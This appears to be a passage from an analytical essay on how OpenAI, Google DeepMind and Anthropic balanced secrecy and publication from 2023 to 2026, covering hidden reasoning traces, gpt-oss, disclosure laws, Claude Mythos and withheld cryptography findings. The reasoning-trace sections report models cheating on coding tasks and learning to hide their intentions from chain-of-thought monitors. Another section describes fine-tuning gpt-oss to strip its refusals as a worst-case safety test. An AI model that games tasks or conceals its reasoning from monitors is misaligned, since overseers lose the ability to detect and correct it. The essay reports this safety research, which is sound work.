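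Some of the best-known departures were from the AlphaFold team. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, says that most of the original authors had moved to other teams over the previous year, and that nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company. DeepMind confirmed the internal moves. Some people now worked on projects built around Gemini, others worked on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and another group had gone to Isomorphic Labs.

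John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis in 2024 for AlphaFold 2, had joined an internal team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI programming. In June he announced he was leaving for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went with him.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, said that DeepMind had spent nine years building each project around one great scientific problem with a clear goal. He said it was now concentrating on Gemini systems that help scientists in many fields and may eventually automate part of their work. This change could affect what DeepMind publishes even if nobody tightens the rules again. DeepMind could give away AlphaFold 2 without revealing much about how Google's main products worked, but a paper about a scientific assistant built on Gemini would also be about Gemini.

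Many scientists took the news calmly. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph quotes a DeepMind spokesperson who said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP test, was not surprised, because DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear measure of success and then largely solved it. The public database and the prediction server remain available. Outside researchers have been able to reproduce and extend much of the work, partly because DeepMind had published so much of it.

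Isomorphic Labs has used AlphaFold's methods to build a business, and each new system has been less open than the one before. Anyone could use the code of AlphaFold 2, only non-commercial users can have AlphaFold 3, and Isomorphic keeps its newer system, the Drug Design Engine, for its own use. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) and Isomorphic published a joint policy on preventing the misuse of their biology models, and said they had advanced more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups over the past year. The risk of misuse may have become more serious as the models improved, which would be a reason to restrict them, but it would not explain why only one company should be allowed to use them for drug discovery.

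In January 2026, Hassabis told Semafor that AI was in an "era of full commercialization" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was talking about how to divide scarce computing power between training models and serving customers. Semafor observed that companies were also withholding research they might once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas.

DeepMind still publishes major scientific work that is not closely related to Gemini. In the same month, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how changes in DNA affect the way genes work. DeepMind released the code and weights for non-commercial research, on much the same terms that biologists had won for AlphaFold 3 by protesting.

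## OpenAI after GPT-4: hidden reasoning, open weights and disputes over research, 2024 to 2026

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem.

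OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes several reasoning traces as examples, but OpenAI decided not to show customers the traces for their own questions. ChatGPT users would instead see a summary written by a model. OpenAI had already withheld how it built GPT-4, and it now also withheld much of what its new model wrote.

### OpenAI's reasons for hiding the traces

OpenAI listed three factors in its decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. It explained only the last at length. If a trace is readable and reflects how the model reaches its answer, OpenAI can search it for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. This works only if training does not reward or penalize what the trace says, because a model penalized for writing something improper may simply stop writing it down. OpenAI therefore said it could not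 train the model to make its traces follow company policies or please users.

An untrained trace can contain things OpenAI would not allow in an answer. For example, a model might work out how to do something harmful before refusing. OpenAI did not want users to see such text, so it hid the traces.

OpenAI later published good evidence that training a model to change its reasoning traces is risky. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, describes how OpenAI researchers read a model's trace and caught it cheating on programming tasks. They also found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" could teach it to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. The Decoder covered this finding in *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*.

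But this is a reason not to train the traces, and OpenAI could show them to customers without training them. Showing them could still lead to training indirectly, because if customers complained about offensive traces, OpenAI would be under pressure to clean them up in training. The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* gives avoiding this pressure as one of OpenAI's two main incentives for secrecy, along with keeping its advantage over competing developers.

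### How a hidden trace hinders competitors

The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on o1's reasoning. Such training is a form of distillation, in which a competitor sends the model thousands of hard problems, keeps the responses that lead to correct answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them.

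Distillation works much better with the reasoning traces, because they make up most of what the model writes. Suppose a trace is 5,000 tokens long and the final answer is 50. A competitor who sees only the answer gets about 1% of the text and can't see how the model noticed a mistake or chose a better method. A summary reveals more, but it leaves out most of the steps.

A competitor can still develop its own training method without seeing the traces. For mathematics and programming, it can reward its model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. This takes more experiments and computing power than copying a finished model's reasoning, so hiding the traces delays competitors. A careful company might want that delay for safety work, but OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

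### Objections from developers and researchers

Willison called the policy "a big step backwards". He built software with language models and wanted to see how they had handled a complicated request. If o1 gave a wrong answer, a developer could not look for the step where the reasoning had failed. Developers using o1 through the API did not even get the summary. OpenAI also charged the same rate for hidden tokens as for visible ones, and recommended allowing about 25,000 hidden tokens.

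Keeping the reasoning traces secret also made the models harder to use. A model does better on a long task if it can return to its earlier reasoning, but a customer's program cannot send back a trace it never received. OpenAI's new interface, the Responses API, could supply the earlier reasoning for the customer. The developer Sean Goedecke did not object to keeping the traces secret, but thought it "a bit underhanded" to promote the interface as simpler when its purpose was to work around that secrecy.

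The more serious problem for safety researchers was that they could do little to test OpenAI's main assumption. OpenAI wrote that monitoring would work "assuming" the trace was legible and faithful to the model's reasoning, but outsiders could see only summaries of o1's traces.

OpenAI could share the traces with trusted testers without revealing them to competitors, and it later did. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta with access to the models' chains of thought. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published. This arrangement suggests that OpenAI was more likely protecting a commercial asset than trying to avoid scrutiny, though a few selected testers cannot replace a whole field of researchers.

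### DeepSeek and "the wrong side of history"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to o1. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the training method, and R1 showed users its full reasoning trace. DeepSeek also trained smaller, downloadable models on text from R1, which demonstrated how useful traces are for distillation. OpenAI's secrecy had protected its lead for only about four months, and developers could now get traces to train on from R1.

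OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek might have stolen its intellectual property, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman: OpenAI Has Been On the 'Wrong Side of History'*. OpenAI had good reason to fear copying if the allegation was true.

On January 31, Altman and other OpenAI leaders answered questions on Reddit. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* quotes Altman as calling R1 "a very good model" and predicting that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years. One user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. Altman replied that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history".

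The headlines left out much of Altman's answer, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Altman added that some colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority. He said OpenAI needed a different "open source strategy", but made no specific promise about publishing research.

Within a week, OpenAI began showing more of the reasoning of its new model, o3-mini. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025) notes that R1 already showed its full reasoning, and that OpenAI's summaries had sometimes been wrong. OpenAI had not revised its statements about the dangers of showing traces since September, so the timing strongly suggests that the change in competition affected how much it showed. OpenAI did not abandon secrecy, however, and in 2026 *What Is Reasoning* still described the traces of closed models as usually hidden.

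### The gpt-oss models

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model scored close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial reasoning models, on many tests. It could run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model needed only 16 gigabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) discloses much more than the GPT-4 report did, but unevenly.

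| Part of the model | What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Weights | Both models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification |
| Design | 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, with the number of layers and other dimensions |
| Computing power | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger model |
| Training text | "Trillions of tokens", mainly on science, programming and general knowledge |
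| Reinforcement learning | Techniques similar to those OpenAI used for its o3 model, without the details |
| Reasoning traces | Visible in full |

The figure for computing power can be used to estimate roughly how many operations training took, which was impossible for GPT-4. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that rate, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, ten times as many as for GPT-3.

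Most of the other disclosures revealed little that competitors could not have found themselves, since anyone who has a model's weights can work out its design, and anyone who runs it can read its reasoning traces. OpenAI described the training text and the reinforcement learning method only in outline. These are much harder to recover from the weights and would have helped a competitor most.

OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's reasoning traces to look acceptable, because it wanted developers and researchers to be able to monitor them. It warned developers to filter or summarise the traces before showing them to users. It could have offered o1's traces to API customers with the same warning, so its concern about offensive text does not fully explain why it hid them from developers. Protecting its best models from distillation is a better explanation.

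### Testing gpt-oss for the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often a model refused dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning tools to train the larger model to comply with harmful requests, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not try to increase the model's ability to improve AI systems, the third danger that OpenAI tracks,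 because they thought that ability was far from a worrying level.

OpenAI's threshold for concern is a level of ability it calls "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared their altered models with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that level.

The extra training removed nearly all refusals and improved the model's biology scores. The model still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to reduce biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

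The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The altered model scored below o3 on hacking puzzles, and neither model completed any exercise in simulated computer networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, but would risk discovery on somebody else's live system.

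OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered models remained below the High level. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It withheld the altered models and described the training only in general terms. Safety is a convincing reason for withholding this material, because it was the dangerous part of the work.

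The tests could still have underestimated the risk. Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, and they acknowledged that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its training text. Most of the tests also measured harmless skills related to an attack, because measuring the harmful skills themselves would be dangerous.

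The researchers also compared gpt-oss with models people could already download, and concluded that it might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. This conclusion depended on what other companies had released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1, but two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the work and narrowed the gap. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers had not given the other models the same extra training.

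This reasoning has the same weakness as it did with GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to the High level or beyond, so developers should also consider a model's total risk.

### The timing of the release

DeepSeek's success gave OpenAI both a safety argument and a commercial argument for releasing weights. Once people could download capable reasoning models elsewhere, releasing another of similar strength would add little danger and lose OpenAI fewer customers.

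OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe enough to release, and it also had commercial reasons to do so. Developers were starting to build on Chinese models, and OpenAI could win some of them back without giving away its best work. It also made gpt-oss compatible with its Responses API, so developers who began with the free model could easily switch to a paid one.

Altman made his remark about history within two weeks of R1's release, when OpenAI had no new evidence that releasing weights was safe, so competition was probably the main reason for the policy change. Safety concerns still limited the change, since OpenAI ran an expensive test that could have stopped the release.

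### The patent pledge

In *Our approach to patents*, OpenAI pledged to use its patents "only defensively", as long as nobody brings a claim against it or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". The page is now dated February 4, 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to October 11, 2024. The lawyers Bloomberg Law consulted thought OpenAI might be preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from firms that make their money by enforcing patents.

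At its founding, OpenAI had promised to share any patents with the world. The newer pledge is weaker because OpenAI did not define "harm", which might include taking its customers. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, doubted that the pledge was legally binding. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, he also pointed out that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. Trade secrets matter most for its publication policy. An inventor must describe an invention publicly to patent it, so a promise about patents does not require OpenAI to disclose the methods it keeps secret.

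### Brundage's departure

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expected to publish less research in general but expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Disputes over its policy and economic research raised doubts about whether it was sharing such research.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as senior adviser on the company's and the world's readiness for AGI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had "become too much" for him.

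He said he also left because he wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy advice from someone with a financial interest. He also felt he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he had to say. He found it hard to rank his reasons, so his departure does not show that the publication rules alone drove him out.

Brundage was well placed to judge the rules, and his account is more believable because he was otherwise friendly to OpenAI and still encouraged people to work there. But he did not name a paper that the company had blocked. He said the review had grown stricter as public attention increased, which suggests that OpenAI was more concerned about its reputation than about misuse. OpenAI had also offered his next project funding and early access to models, and promised not to review the project's publications in advance.

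### The dispute over economic research

When Brundage left, OpenAI split up his team. Its economists moved to a group under Aaron Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research that reflected badly on AI, such as work on job losses, and that at least two members of the economics team had left because of it.

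One was Tom Cunningham, who had left in September and joined METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Landymore adds in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that an outside economist who had worked with OpenAI thought the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology.

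Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. He wrote that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was putting AI into the world as well as studying it. He did not think it should avoid difficult subjects. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research, saying it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji and that the team studied both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

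OpenAI can publish more economic research and still withhold the least flattering results, so the expansion does not settle whether it does. Kwon's message is also ambiguous. A company might reasonably want to suggest a remedy when it reports a problem, but requiring researchers to find a remedy for unemployment before publishing may delay their work for a very long time.

The team's place in the company gives the critics some support. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who was known for handling political crises. The team's published findings include an estimate that AI saved the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Still, most of the critics were anonymous, and the published accounts do not identify a specific study that OpenAI stopped.

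If the accusation is true, safety is a poor explanation. An estimate of how many jobs AI will replace would not help a criminal or show a competitor how to train a model. It could help governments prepare, but it could also turn voters and regulators against the company. Altman had already complained in 2023 that a report by Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, made the company look worse than Anthropic.

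### The safety research OpenAI published

OpenAI has been more open about technical safety research, even when the results were unwelcome. In its 2025 work on reasoning traces, it showed that its own models cheated and that an obvious remedy could make the cheating harder to detect. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, was more reassuring, because a model that cannot easily control what appears in its trace is less able to hide bad behaviour from a monitor.

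But if a model can do the important reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the trace will miss it, which would weaken OpenAI's original safety reason for not training o1's traces.

OpenAI therefore seems to have kept to the charter better on technical safety than on policy. One likely reason is that its safety findings are useful to other laboratories and help OpenAI recruit researchers and influence how the industry tests its models, while a forecast of mass unemployment has few such benefits for the company.

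### The principles of 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them commits OpenAI to publishing research, even on safety and policy. Altman did not say whether the new principles replaced the charter. He promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed, but he did not explain why the new ones included no commitment to publish.

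Altman wrote that power over very advanced AI should not belong to a few companies, and that OpenAI wanted to put AGI in the hands of as many people as possible. He meant mainly that people should be able to use it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that he did not mention having many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. In his 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever had similarly distinguished between sharing the benefits and sharing the science.

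Altman also called OpenAI's concern about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading the company to release its systems gradually and learn from how people used them. The worry may have been reasonable at the time, even though little harm followed. Altman did not say what the episode implied for OpenAI's strongest models, whose weights the company still keeps private.

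## Governments and the publication of risks and dangerous findings, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to publish. Governments then began pushing developers to disclose more about the risks of their models, first by seeking promises and later by passing laws. In 2026, when AI models began to find serious weaknesses in widely used software and cryptography, the US government also helped decide what to keep secret.

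### Promises and laws on disclosing risks

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and a larger group made similar ones at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 into law that September.

| Commitment or law | In effect from | What developers must publish | What they may leave out |
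|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | A report on safety tests, limitations and social risks for each public release more powerful than existing models | Results on dangerous abilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | How they assess and manage severe risks, and what part outsiders play | Material that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
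| EU code of practice | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later | Summaries of their safety framework and of their report on each model, where these help to assess or reduce the gravest risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

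The voluntary commitments let each company decide what was too dangerous or too valuable to disclose. In Seoul, however, the companies promised to give their home governments the more detailed information they withheld from the public, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had also agreed in October 2023 to a voluntary code from the G7 group of rich democracies that included a promise to report publicly on its systems' abilities and limitations.

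The European code is voluntary too, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The strictest part covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer of such a model must send a full report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

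Signatories must also record a model's size, design and training computation and give these to the AI Office if it asks. European officials, but not competitors, can therefore obtain the kind of information that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. The AI Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the main websites they copied text from, but nothing else about how they build their models. Developers have until August 2027 to publish this summary for models released before August 2025.

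SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a risk summary by the time they release a model and say what outside testers contributed. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. By comparison, Anthropic gives two reasons for the redactions in its roadmap but doesn't say which reason applies to which redaction. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

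California's threshold may exclude some important models, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The law did not require a report on those models if Sam McCandlish's figures for them include all the later stages of training. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

None of these rules requires developers to return to traditional research publishing. A developer can obey them all and tell the public nothing about its training methods, since all but the White House commitments explicitly protect commercial secrets. Governments asked for documents that help people judge a model's risks, and mostly did not ask for capabilities research.

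### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, before any of the laws applied, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Given that claim, the voluntary White House commitment almost certainly covered the model, but Google published no model card. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming".

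The six-page card appeared about three weeks after the release. In May, Google said it would publish a more detailed technical report when it made the final version available to everyone. The longer report came out in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, published the letter. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also complained that the card gave no substantive detail about outside tests, and that Google would not say whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part.

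Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said the institute and other outside testers had examined its models, including Gemini 2.5. This answered one of the complaints, because Google had avoided the same question in April. But in its statement Google did not say when the tests took place, what they found, or why the card was late.

The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. The March version was a "preview", and Google had tied its full report to the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable. Their definition is better for judging risk, because misusing a preview can do as much harm as misusing the same model under another name. SB 53 comes close to that definition. It exempts access that a developer gives mainly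 for building or evaluating a model, but a preview open to the general public would probably count as deployment.

OpenAI had exploited similar gaps. In February 2025, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* listed the system cards OpenAI had published since signing the White House commitments. It dated the GPT-4o card to August 2024, three months after the model's release. OpenAI also promised to publish a card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, before expanding access, although some customers were already using the tool. Later that year, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a reasonable case, because the White House commitment was worded to apply only to models that went beyond the existing frontier.

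Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be fastest and first, which suggests that haste caused Google's delay. Fear of misuse does not explain it, because a summary of safety tests would have been no more dangerous in March than in April. Competition can therefore reduce what a company publishes even when the company has no secret to protect, because it may release a model before anyone has finished the paperwork.

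### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Governments wanted more disclosure about risks, but some findings are dangerous to publish. OpenAI had faced a milder form of this problem in 2019, when it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write spam and fake news. Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger in April 2026, when it declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

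Anthropic (2026) announced on April 7 that it would instead provide the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that much of the internet runs on. According to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026), Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model. Carvão called the arrangement a departure from earlier releases of leading commercial models.

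Anthropic was also withholding information about the flaws. In a technical post, it said that publishing the details would be irresponsible because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. It was following coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, which DeepMind practises too. These were ordinary software flaws and the software makers could send their users a fix, so Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's warning to AI researchers against borrowing too freely from computer security does not apply here.

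The restriction meets the test of whether a laboratory withheld the dangerous part, because Anthropic kept back the model and the unrepaired flaws but published the system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before issued a system card for a model it did not sell. Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the safety reason convincing and accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare.

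Anthropic gained more than publicity from the arrangement, because the partners included some of the largest buyers of AI. The credits also cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it sets the price of using its own model. These benefits reduce the sacrifice, but they do not better explain what Anthropic withheld.

Anthropic later widened access in steps. In October 2026 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks. These covered several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had made a similar choice in September, saying it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to impress investors while reassuring governments, so a reputation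 for careful release also had financial value.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic has published some of its models' discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported weaknesses in a proposed signature scheme and in a deliberately reduced version of a common cipher. The weaknesses did not affect any system in use. On November 30, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged that the research posed no practical threat.

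Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the main points on December 3. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and was unrelated to the research Anthropic had just published. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He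 saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies identified themselves on December 5, two days after the *Financial Times* reported their role. In a joint statement that both posted (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They added that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

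They did not name the algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

### What the secrecy protected

Safety explains this decision better than it explains almost any other by the three laboratories. Anthropic published its findings in July and November, when no system in use was at risk, and withheld the ones that affected working systems. The company and the subject were the same in both cases, so the level of danger is the obvious reason Anthropic treated the findings differently.

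The companies' joint action is further evidence. A laboratory usually keeps a result secret in the hope that its rivals do not have it, but both companies had this one, so secrecy gave neither a lead over the other. Each also gave up the chance to publish first and take credit for a major result in cryptography.

Security researchers have long delayed publication to give others time to repair a flaw. DeepMind's researchers, for example, gave OpenAI about 90 days to fix a weakness in ChatGPT before they published it. A weakness in the mathematics of cryptography takes longer to fix, because no single manufacturer can send out a repair. Every organisation that uses the affected methods has to replace them, and Britain's deadline for doing so in its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

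The details may not stay secret that long. Two laboratories separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, and they acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Withholding the details therefore gives defenders some time, but how much depends on the progress of laboratories that the US government does not control.

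The companies still gained some commercial benefit, since the announcement advertised what the unreleased models could do, and cooperation may have improved their standing with the government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called such cooperation essential and reminded the companies of their promises in the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September 2026 accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

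The word "methods" could also cover both the mathematics of the weaknesses, which an attacker could use, and how the companies trained and directed models capable of finding them, which competitors would want to know. Safety is a good reason to withhold both for now, but the second would remain valuable to the companies after everyone had replaced the weak algorithms. The reason for withholding the discovery dates is less clear. The dates might help an adversary judge how hard the work was, but they would also show how promptly the companies told the government.

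In the cryptography case, the companies told a government that could organise a defence, and the public learned how to respond to the problem but not how to exploit it. By contrast, OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and design secret mainly for competitive reasons, and there was no flaw for anyone to repair while those details were withheld.

### Who decides what the public learns

The US government's part in the decision caused further difficulties. The day before the joint statement, Christopher Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, complained that, as he understood it, experts who knew the details had agreed to keep quiet and risked losing access if they spoke. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) also criticised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, for not naming any algorithms. He feared that people working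 from rumours would rush the replacement and disrupt important systems.

The week's events partly support his view. The warnings confused even cybersecurity experts, and the price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the December 5 statements as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the government to calm people. The companies clarified who had made the discoveries and that the post-quantum standards were safe, but system operators still had no official information about which algorithms were weak.

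Soghoian's deeper objection was that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may benefit when a weakness stays secret. He did not claim that the agency had known about these weaknesses, and its public call to replace older methods reduces whatever it could gain from exploiting them. But he noted that the government's usual process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. He wanted people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

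The companies gave no date for publishing the findings. Once few systems depend on the weak algorithms, there will be little safety reason to withhold the mathematics. What Anthropic and OpenAI release at that point will be better evidence of their motives than anything they said in December.

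## What counts of papers and transparency scores show

Counts of papers and systematic checks of what companies disclose can help test whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now publish less about how they build models and more about safety. Researchers' figures leave little doubt that the companies disclose very little about how they build their models, but the evidence that they publish more about safety is weaker.

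### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. For each company's main model, the researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company has disclosed, and each yes earns one point. The questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and its use after release.

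A vague answer earns nothing. In their 2024 report on GPT-4, the researchers gave OpenAI no point for its data sources, because a general reference to the internet or to licensed material did not count. They would have accepted the amount of training data rounded to one significant figure, but OpenAI did not give it. OpenAI did earn a point for explaining how it had filtered out erotic text. In 2025 it said it had trained its o3 model on data from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* again records a zero for that answer. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

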